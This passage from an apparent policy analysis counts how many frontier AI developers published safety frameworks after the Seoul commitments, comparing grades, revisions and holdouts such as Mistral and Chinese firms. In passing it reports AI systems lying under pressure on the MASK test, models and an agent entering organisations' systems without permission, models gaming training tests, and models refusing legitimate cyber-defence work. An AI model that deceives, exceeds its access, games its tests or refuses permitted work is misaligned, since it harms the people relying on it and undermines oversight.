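The eight were also probably more reluctant to begin with, since they were the companies that still had not published after a public deadline prompted the others to do so. That is compatible with a theory of slow persuasion. It fits a cascade theory less well, because a cascade should lead reluctant companies to publish too.

### New laws and the count in 2026

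A law can produce new adopters even where voluntary adoption has stalled. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, it requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites. These are developers that have trained, or are training, a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps) and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

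Most of the companies that meet these conditions had already published a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which were among METR's twelve. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says the thresholds capture only three models, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI, whereas Brookings thought that no model yet met the computing threshold. Neither source names a company that had no framework before the law.

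Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. In their view, California still has to decide which companies such policies should cover. A lower threshold could bring in firms that have never published a safety framework.

For now, the signs of activity in 2026 come from companies that had adopted the norm long before:

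- Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July, according to METR's *Published company policies* and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which dates the latest to 8 July. Longterm Wiki's copy of the METR index also shows a separate Frontier Compliance Framework from March.
- Meta replaced its framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and by October had renamed it again, as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.
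- Naver presented version 2.0 in July. It extends the framework from models to the services built on them, and Naver now refers to the 2024 version as a beta.

Revisions had been common in 2025 too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and AI systems that copy and adapt themselves without human help. These revisions suggest that the adopters don't regard their frameworks as a formality they completed in Paris, though revising a framework doesn't increase the number of adopters.

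The best-supported count for December 2026 is therefore still twelve of twenty, though it is less certain than the count a year earlier. Two of the eight holdouts, Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026. The status of the other six, 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, is well documented only up to December 2025. If one or two of them have published since, the share is 65 or 70 percent, which would not amount to a rush.

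### Choosing a different group

The twenty signatories only partly match the frontier developers, so the share is also worth calculating for the companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades what it considers the leading AI companies on their safety practices. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

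The institute started with companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so before and were still investing in new frontier systems. It judged capability partly by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research towards superintelligence. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date.

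Five of the nine companies (56 percent) had a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had none. The share with a framework was close to that among the signatories.

| Group | Seoul summit, May 2024 | October 2024 | March 2025 | Latest firm count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty signatories | 3 (15%) | 5 (25%) | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%), December 2025 |
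| Sixteen original signatories | 3 (19%) | 4 (25%) | 10 (63%) | 10 (63%), December 2025 |
| Nine companies in the index | 3 (33%) | 3 (33%) | 5 (56%) | 5 (56%), June 2026 |

The totals are similar, but the groups are very different. Seven of METR's twelve adopters are not in the index: Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The index also includes two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, that never signed the commitments. Together, the signatories and the index cover 22 companies, of which 12 (55 percent) have frameworks. Five of the nine leading companies have one (56 percent), as do seven of the other thirteen (54 percent). So the norm has not spread further among the leading companies than among the rest, even though it started with three of them.

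The share depends heavily on which companies the index covers. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered the same companies except Mistral, so the share was five of eight, or 63 percent. Adding Mistral reduced it to 56 percent, though no company had changed its behaviour. Leaving out both Mistral, the only European company, and DeepSeek, which the institute kept by exception, would raise it to five of seven, or 71 percent.

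Still, the share is at least one-third for any reasonable choice of group, so the share check gives the same answer whichever list we use, as long as a published framework of any quality counts. With twelve adopters, the share would fall below one-third only if the group had at least 37 members, and few people would say that there are 37 frontier developers. With the index's five adopters, the group would need at least sixteen members.

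The choice of group has a much larger effect on when adoption passed one-third. For the original sixteen, the date is again no later than 8 February 2025, when Microsoft became at least the sixth of them to publish. For the nine in the index, adoption reached exactly one-third before the Seoul commitments existed, when Google DeepMind became the third to publish on 17 May 2024.

If the nine are the right group, the February rush no longer comes immediately after the one-third mark. Two of the six remaining companies, Meta and xAI, published in the ten months after the Seoul summit, the same one-third share of holdouts as in the eight months before it. None of the last four published in the fifteen months to June 2026. Adoption was steady and then stopped, with no acceleration at any point. The calculation involves some hindsight, since the institute chose these nine in 2026 and a list made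 in early 2024 would have looked different. DeepSeek, for instance, became widely known only around the time of the Paris summit.

Publication varies far more by a company's nationality than by its position at the frontier. Nine of the eleven American signatories (82 percent) have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. In the index, all five American companies have one and the other four don't, if Google DeepMind is counted as American because of its parent company. If the norm has tipped anywhere, it has tipped in the American industry. The average over all countries doesn't show this, just as a worldwide average wouldn't show that a norm was universal among liberal states and rare elsewhere.

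### If signing is enough

Counting signatures instead of frameworks makes adoption look almost complete. Seven of the index's nine companies (78 percent) signed the Seoul commitments, as did 20 of the 22 companies on the combined list (91 percent). Among signatories, the share is 100 percent by definition.

On this count, adoption went from zero to 16 of the 22 companies in a single announcement on 21 May 2024. It passed one-third that day, so there is no earlier pace to compare with the later one. Four more companies signed just before the Paris summit, and METR had counted no others by December 2025. Signing, too, has happened only when governments were about to hold a summit.

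The share is lower when counting only companies that kept their whole promise. The Midas Project checked the original sixteen signatories against the text of their promise and reported in a press release on 19 February 2025 that a majority, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to keep at least one component (EIN Presswire, 2025). At most seven of the sixteen, or 44 percent, could therefore have kept the whole promise, compared with the 63 percent that had published something by March.

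## Whether late and thin frameworks count as adoption

Excluding late frameworks barely changes the count of adopters. Of the twelve companies with a framework, only xAI clearly had nothing usable ready for the Paris deadline. The count depends far more on how much a framework must contain to qualify as adoption, and ranges from two to fourteen of the twenty signatories.

### The Seoul text as a checklist

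To count toward the promise, a document must be a safety framework focused on severe risks from frontier models. The eight commitments, which AGORA reproduces, also give an outsider seven things to look for: thresholds, the basis for them, mitigations, a process for a model that reaches a threshold, a pledge to hold a model back if no safeguard is enough, accountability, and transparency.

The thresholds, the process and the pledge are the elements that could stop a release. A company with good accountability and transparency but no thresholds would report openly on a practice that never constrains it.

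### IBM, Samsung and NVIDIA

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. It describes how the company's existing governance and culture support responsible AI, and says that they align with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. This is a weaker claim than saying that IBM has done what the commitments ask. If METR is right that IBM published no framework for severe risks, the document does not meet the entry condition, however good the company's accountability arrangements are.

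Samsung's framework does not count as adoption because it covers AI that runs on the company's own devices, and a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be a frontier model.

IBM and Samsung could arguably count as adopters. METR left their papers out of the twelve in its March 2025 comparison, but a footnote called them "similar documents" published in response to the commitments. If a company with no frontier model has nothing to write a framework about, that is a reason to drop IBM and Samsung from the group rather than count them as adopters. Dropping them would make the share twelve of eighteen, or 67 percent.

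NVIDIA meets the entry condition, since its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* covers the right kind of model, and both METR and Stelling and colleagues include it among the twelve. But it scored 11 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of Stelling and colleagues' assessment that covers thresholds, and only Naver and Cohere scored lower. Those two also scored lower overall, so anyone who rejects NVIDIA's document as too thin should reject theirs too.

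### xAI's draft and final versions

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) bears the date 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it put no limits on anything xAI was then building or selling. The company promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. It missed that date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came on 20 August, 102 days late by xAI's own schedule and more than six months after the Paris deadline. xAI also posted a copy of the draft dated 20 February, but counting from then only moves the due date to 20 May.

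In the draft, xAI used "X%" as a placeholder for the thresholds on six tests of knowledge or skill useful in biological or cyber attacks, and added an example value for each. The example values were strict. The one for a test of practical virology was 15 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities. According to the draft's reference scores, existing models had already exceeded the example values on four of the six tests.

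xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, differs from the draft on most points of the checklist.

| Element | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Placeholders with example values | Two firm limits |
| Basis | Reference scores, but no reasons for the example values | SecureBio, a biosecurity group, helped build one test, but xAI gives no reasons for either limit |
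| Mitigations | Examples that xAI "may potentially" use | Training models to refuse, written instructions to the model, and filters |
| Process | In an emergency, xAI "would" cut off users or shut down a system | xAI "may" do so |
| Pledge | Implied by the thresholds, except where expected benefits outweigh the risks | Implied by the two limits, with a similar exception |
| Accountability | xAI intends to name people responsible for each risk | xAI names them |
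| Transparency | xAI "may" publish test results and reviews of its compliance | The same |

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a detailed critique from AI Lab Watch, treats the loss of the test thresholds as the biggest change from the draft. The August version did drop the thresholds for the six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, but it covers xAI's current models and makes a limit on lying, which was an example in the draft, a condition for release. xAI also listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and said it used filters to block help with them.

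The two firm limits restrain xAI only slightly. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In one MASK question, a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant has to tell a tourist whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally and counts a lie if the answers conflict. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals. AI Lab Watch also argues that a 50 percent limit would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

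xAI soon released a model that exceeded it. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company brought out Grok Code Fast 1 one week after publishing the framework, with a MASK score of 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own. The episode counts against xAI, but it also shows the value of a numerical threshold, even a lax one. Outsiders could see that the company had crossed it, which is what the Seoul text intended.

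xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a later version from the end of December, keeps both limits and adds that the document complies with California's new law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, covers four areas of risk instead of two and requires a full assessment at least once a year. It also says xAI will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is the closest the company has come to the Seoul pledge. But the part on how xAI decides what is acceptable contains no numbers, so a breach like that of Grok Code Fast 1 would be harder to prove.

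### Three sets of grades

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, also graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025. Ten had failed to publicly fulfil every component, six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project did not name the six in its announcement, but METR also lists six original signatories without a framework. If they are the same companies, the other four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, had published a framework but still fell short.

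That leaves six of sixteen companies, or 38 percent, that fulfilled every component. But the Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so a framework can evidently contain every component and still be poor.

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, used a finer scale. They scored how fully each framework addressed each of 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 percent, and gave less credit for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked all 780. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

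Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best-scoring practices on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. This weakens the excuse that the field is young, because each of those practices is already in some competitor's framework. Companies' lowest scores include some on the criteria that matter most for the checklist. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

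These scores also have limits. They measure whether a commitment is on paper, so a company could score well on thresholds it set far too high. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The 2026 revision of the study still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, because the third version came out after the assessment closed.

The most recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies' safety frameworks on how each identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The table shows these grades beside the SaferAI scores for the twelve companies with a framework.

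| Company | First framework | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before 2025 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Before 2025 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Before 2025 | 20% | C |
| Magic | Before 2025 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Before 2025 | 10% | Not graded |
| G42 | Around the deadline | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Around the deadline | 21% | C- |
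| Microsoft | Around the deadline | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Around the deadline | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Around the deadline | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | Around the deadline | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Around the deadline | 8% | Not graded |

Among the companies without a framework, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher than two of the companies without one. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulations they work under. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and said this made the thresholds effectively non-binding. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the latest version of xAI's framework took effect.

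### Whether later adopters wrote thinner frameworks

If companies publish mainly for appearances, those that waited for the deadline should have thinner frameworks than those that published early. The SaferAI scores allow a rough test of this.

The five companies that published before 2025 average 21.6 percent, and the seven deadline adopters average 17.3 percent. The medians are closer, at 20 and 18 percent. The difference in averages could easily be due to chance, because 156 of the 792 ways to pick five of the twelve companies, about one in five, give an average at least as high as the early group's.

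The early group's lead also depends entirely on Anthropic and OpenAI. The other three early adopters average 13.7 percent, less than the deadline adopters. A split at the Seoul summit fits the scores better than a split at the Paris deadline. The three companies that published before Seoul average 29 percent, against 15.8 percent for the nine that came later. This is weak evidence that frameworks became thinner once governments started asking for them, because three companies are very few and it is easy to find a dividing line after seeing the scores.

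The test also favours the early adopters because Stelling and colleagues scored the versions in force during their study, and Anthropic and OpenAI had had more time to revise their frameworks. The difference between first editions may have been even smaller.

The index grades suggest a stronger link with publication date. The five graded companies with frameworks rank in the order they first published them, from Anthropic down to xAI. But the panel could consider more than the frameworks' text, and the companies that cared most about safety may have both started earlier and done better work.

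An earlier set of promises offers a comparison that covers more companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in two rounds, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had external experts attack its models to find flaws. The researchers looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

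| When the companies signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Here the later signers clearly did worse. Wang and colleagues doubt that the July 2023 group's two extra months explain its lead over the September group, since both had signed more than fifteen months before they were scored. They suggest that the commitments already suited the July companies' businesses better. Some commitments also made little sense for some signers. For example, a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few of its own to protect from theft.

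Inflection AI is an exception. It signed in the first round but scored only 36.7 percent, and it is now one of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework.

The eight companies that appear in both studies rank in nearly the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in each, and NVIDIA and Cohere the bottom two. The two sets of promises had different dates and contents, so the consistency suggests that the kind of company matters more than when it adopts. Large developers with safety teams write fuller documents whether they adopt early or late. For example, Meta adopted at the deadline, and Stelling and colleagues still scored it slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

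This is mixed evidence for the cascade theory. If later adopters had copied the form of earlier frameworks without the content, scores would show a clear drop at the deadline, and they don't. But scores are low in both groups, so the early adopters did not set a high standard for the others to copy.

### Thin first versions and later revisions

A company with a weak framework can argue that it is a starting point. The Seoul text supports this, since it allows signatories' approaches to evolve. A first version also gives critics something specific to criticize. For example, critics were able to accuse xAI of exceeding its limit on lying only because xAI had published one.

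Some frameworks have improved. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with adding detail on identifying risks and on how attacks might unfold, and describes recent versions from five companies, including xAI, as fuller than earlier ones. At least some of this work coincided with new legal deadlines, so not all of it is evidence of voluntary learning.

But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments became weaker between versions with no clear justification, and that without a change log, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making them depend on competitors. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's law, while its more detailed policy stayed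 voluntary.

On the checklist, companies have mostly expanded their mitigations and their account of the risks, while making the pledge to hold a model back more conditional. The reply about first versions is fair for a company whose thresholds are still vague after a year, but it doesn't apply to one that removed a clear pledge.

### Strict and lenient counts

How many companies have adopted the norm depends on which of these shortcomings one is willing to overlook.

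| What counts as adoption | Adopters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any document published in response to the Seoul commitments, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| A framework for severe risks, by METR's count | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The same, without xAI while it had only a draft | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Both capability thresholds and conditions for halting development | 5 to 8 of 20 | 25 to 40% |
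| Every component publicly fulfilled, according to the Midas Project in February 2025 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| At least half of the 54 percent that a company could reach by copying its peers | 2 of 20 | 10% |

The fourth row is a range because METR counted the two elements separately. It found one at nine of the twelve companies and the other at eight, so between five and eight companies have both. The row's criterion may be slightly too strict, since the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds.

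The lenient count is too generous for judging a norm about severe risks, because it includes two documents that do not address such risks from frontier models. The standard in the last row goes beyond what the companies promised. The fourth row gives the most useful strict standard, because a framework with neither thresholds nor a commitment to stop cannot prevent a dangerous release. By that standard, it is unclear whether adoption has reached even seven companies, the one-third minimum.

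A still stricter standard would count only companies that follow their frameworks, as commitment VI requires, but nobody can apply it yet. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, its framework then called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the requirement. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside analysts disagreed, and no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

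## Developers outside China without a framework

Mistral is the clearest holdout outside China. It signed the Seoul commitments, still builds large general-purpose models, and had published no framework by June 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Inflection AI also signed without publishing one, but they are less clearly frontier developers. Several well-funded companies that started or grew after the summit never signed.

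### Mistral and Large 4

The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral 0.33 points out of 4.3. It found no safety framework, no public plan for monitoring models used inside the company, and no commitment to notify governments of serious incidents. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The institute's evidence ends in June, but no Mistral framework has been found since, so the company probably still had none in December.

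In the meantime Mistral has released a much stronger model, Large 4, which it trained on 3,800 NVIDIA chips in its own data centres. It launched a preview on 6 October and released the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify the model, on 29 October. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) places Large 4 level with the best open-weight models and behind the best closed ones. Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, about the same as the Chinese model GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent.

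Because Large 4 trails the best closed models, Mistral could argue that it isn't a frontier developer in the Seoul sense and that its promise no longer applies. That argument would be hard to make while Mistral tells customers it has nearly caught up. According to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in September that the American companies' lead was "not extremely large", and he expected Mistral's next model to close the gap "very significantly".

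The gap is smaller in cybersecurity, one of the areas where frameworks often set thresholds. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it, the highest of any model. Some leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result reflects refusals as much as skill. Mistral's science chief, Pierre Stock, called the final version the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows two other open models ahead of it on a broader index of finding and fixing flaws.

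Mistral did safety work before it released the weights. It gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation to attack. In Mistral's tests, the final model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it measured.

With a framework, Mistral would also have stated in advance what test result would stop a release. On 6 October, while the attacks on the model were still going on, it announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month. Outsiders cannot know what finding, if any, would have delayed the release. Further training during those weeks raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 28 to 41 percent, so the testers started with a weaker model than the one the public received.

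Stock told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant to reassure businesses that fear losing access to a closed model, as happened in June when an American export-control directive made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks. But Mistral also cannot recall Large 4 if someone trains the refusals out of it.

### What Mistral has said about severe risks

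Mensch doubted the premise of safety frameworks before his company promised to write one. The Future of Life Institute quotes a 2024 interview in which he called the debate on existential risk "ill defined" and said there was little scientific evidence behind it, including for the claim that language models could help people make biological weapons. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, he dismissed the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) as a "pseudo-religious endeavor". His scepticism therefore doesn't explain what changed between signing and the deadline.

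In February 2026 Mensch told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He thought some large companies used exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He considered AI's influence on how people think and vote the biggest risk in the near future.

He went further in the September interview that Constantin describes, calling the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Recent incidents involving two companies with detailed frameworks gave his claim some support. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests, and in September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission.

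These incidents are a fair reason not to treat a published framework as proof of careful engineering, but they are a weak argument for having no framework. We can't tell whether Mistral has a better record, because the Future of Life Institute found no public incident reports from the company. Mensch accepts that AI agents can "do things that you do not expect" and says businesses need systems to contain them. He disagrees mainly about catastrophic risks.

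Mistral came closest to explaining why it has no framework in its reply to the failing grade, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that the index penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. It also said that having a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a product that fits this view, a small model that checks text and images against rules the customer writes.

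Part of the complaint is reasonable. One of the index's indicators measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training), and a company that releases its weights can hardly score well on that. Open models are also useful for cyber defence. Nolan recounts that after OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models. Those refused much of the work, and the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

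None of this is a reason for Mistral to have no framework. Customers can choose their own controls, but only Mistral can decide whether a model is safe enough to release to everyone. Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases, so a company can publish a framework and still give away weights. A public framework would also address Mistral's objection to secrecy by letting outsiders read how the company makes release decisions.

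Mistral may have a framework that it hasn't published. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for safety documentation that regulators can see. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that the European Commission has been able to demand documents since 2 August. There is no public sign that Mistral has submitted a framework. Submitting one would help regulators, but it would not fulfil the company's promise to publish.

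### The Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection AI

Both TII and Inflection AI were still without a framework on METR's December 2025 list, and neither appears to have said why.

Inflection had largely stopped developing frontier models before it promised to write a safety framework for them. Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the summit, and Inflection then shifted from its chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses.

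TII is a state-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi, best known for its open-weight Falcon models. The largest, released in September 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was one of the biggest open models at the time. Its main language models of 2024 and 2025 had 34 billion or fewer, compared with a trillion in Large 4. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but TII appears to have moved to smaller models. G42, also from the United Arab Emirates, has published a framework, so TII's nationality can't explain why it lacks one.

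The Future of Life Institute also left both developers out of its 2026 index, which is modest evidence that neither was at the frontier that spring. Either could have returned to larger models since.

If so, they are weak evidence against the norm, which is about what a responsible *frontier* developer does. A company that no longer builds frontier models hasn't rejected that standard by publishing nothing, though one that does build them may have. Still, TII and Inflection could easily have kept their word. METR has written an example framework for what it calls "pre-frontier" AI, and even a short statement of what each company would do if its models became much more capable would have been better than nothing.

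Removing both from the group, along with IBM and Samsung, would raise the share of signatories with a framework from 60 percent to 75 percent, or twelve of sixteen. That figure is biased upward because the calculation removes only companies without frameworks, and some adopters may not be at the frontier either. If four of the twelve adopters were also removed, the share would be eight of twelve, or 67 percent.

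### Newer developers that never signed

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, all newer American companies, are the most obvious candidates for the next group of frontier developers. None of them is among the twenty signatories of the Seoul promise. METR's list divides companies by whether they kept that promise, so it is little help in finding out whether these three have frameworks.

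Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with a plan to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before selling any other product. A company that follows this plan could work at the frontier for years without releasing a model. Public attention tends to come with a release, so its peers and customers would have few occasions to ask for a framework. The Seoul commitments cover risks during development, but the company never signed them.

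Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced itself in February 2025, just after the Paris deadline. Its first product, released that October, helps customers fine-tune open models that other companies built. Reflection AI raised $2 billion the same month to build open-weight frontier models in the United States, but it had not yet released one.

None of the three is in the Future of Life Institute's index, which suggests that none had released a leading model by April 2026. The index doesn't show what they have released since, or whether any of them has written a framework.

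AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's new company, belongs on the list of companies to watch. LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). But a senior scientist's views are a poor guide to what a company does, since LeCun was already a prominent sceptic when Meta published its framework in February 2025. It is unclear whether AMI Labs has a framework or a frontier model.

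If these four companies were frontier developers without frameworks, adding them to the combined list of signatories and index companies would lower the share of adopters from twelve of 22 to twelve of 26, or 46 percent, which is still above one-third. The newcomers are more useful as a test of Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, which implies that companies with a reputation to build should adopt the norm early, as Magic did. A newcomer that releases a leading model without a framework would be evidence against this, but one that has released nothing comparable has not yet had to make that choice.

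### Reasons for not publishing

Few of these companies have explained their position, so the last column of the table separates their own statements from inferences based on their circumstances.

| Company | Signed | Frontier model | Framework | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Among the best open models, behind the best closed ones | None by June 2026 | Its leader disputes the premise, but has not given that as the reason |
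| TII | Yes | Probably none recently | None by December 2025 | None stated; may have no frontier model |
| Inflection AI | Yes | Probably none since 2024 | None by December 2025 | None stated; may have no frontier model |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Probably none released by April 2026 | Unclear | None stated |
| Thinking Machines | No | Probably none released by April 2026 | Unclear | None stated |
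| Reflection AI | No | Probably none released by April 2026 | Unclear | None stated |
| AMI Labs | No | Unclear | Unclear | None stated; its founder disputes the premise |

No developer in the table has publicly cited cost or a small staff as a reason for not having a framework, though Mistral could have. According to its own timeline, Mistral hired its hundredth employee on 30 September 2024, about halfway between the Seoul promise and the deadline. A company that size has fewer people to spare for a framework than Google or Microsoft. But Magic, also a start-up, had published its policy by October 2024.

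Writing a framework has since become easier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can copy and adapt for free, and METR also offers it in French. It draws mainly on the European code that Mistral signed. Testing, security and delayed releases cost more than writing the document, and the template does not cover those costs. Mistral has complained of bureaucracy in Europe and asked for simpler regulation, but that complaint is about law, and the Seoul promise was voluntary.

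When a holdout justifies itself, as in the land-mine case, that is some evidence that a norm exists, so the lack of explanations here is weak evidence against one. Mistral is a partial exception, because it defended its approach to safety after an outside index gave it a failing grade. But it did not explain why it had failed to publish what it promised in Seoul.

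## Chinese developers and the Seoul promise

No Chinese company, including those that signed the Seoul commitments, appears to have published its own frontier safety framework. Outside China, 12 of the 17 companies on the combined list of signatories and leading developers have one. Chinese developers do take precautions, and in 2026 two of them changed how they trained or released a model because of its hacking ability. But they took those steps case by case, and they answer mainly to the state. They seem more likely to be following a separate norm than slowly adopting the Seoul one.

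### Three signatories and six non-signatories

The three Chinese companies among the twenty signatories are Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI. Six other large Chinese developers did not sign: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Moonshot, a start-up that makes the Kimi models.

| Company | Signed | Company framework |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
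| 01.AI | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot | No | None by December 2025 |
| Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu | No | None by December 2025 |

The June dates come from the Future of Life Institute's index. The December dates come from METR's list of twelve frameworks, which is open to any developer, whether or not it signed the Seoul promise.

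The evidence for the rest of 2026 is indirect. It comes from *AI Safety in China* (2026), a regular brief by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. The brief's autumn headlines covered a staged release by Z.ai, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work against models that game their training tests, and Moonshot's curbs on hacking skills. No headline up to 29 October announced a Chinese company's first safety framework, which would have been bigger news than most of these. The count was therefore probably still zero in December.

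All three Chinese signatories are among the eight holdouts. If the holdouts had been picked at random from the twenty signatories, the chance of all three being included would be about 5 percent. MiniMax and 01.AI have the excuse that they signed late. 01.AI can also say that it was leaving the frontier, because its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had announced a month before it signed that the company would stop training the largest models. Z.ai has neither excuse, and its models have become much stronger since it signed.

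The non-signatories had at least some chance to join. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, though he does not say which ones. He doubts that the poor response showed a lack of interest. Two weeks before the Paris summit, he hoped that more Chinese companies would sign there and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts, and two more did sign.

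Adding Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to the combined list lowers the share of adopters from 12 of 22 to 12 of 26, or 46 percent. That is still above one-third, but adoption is 71 percent among developers outside China and zero among the nine in China.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Zhipu must also have signed, because Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as new to such promises, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had already made one.

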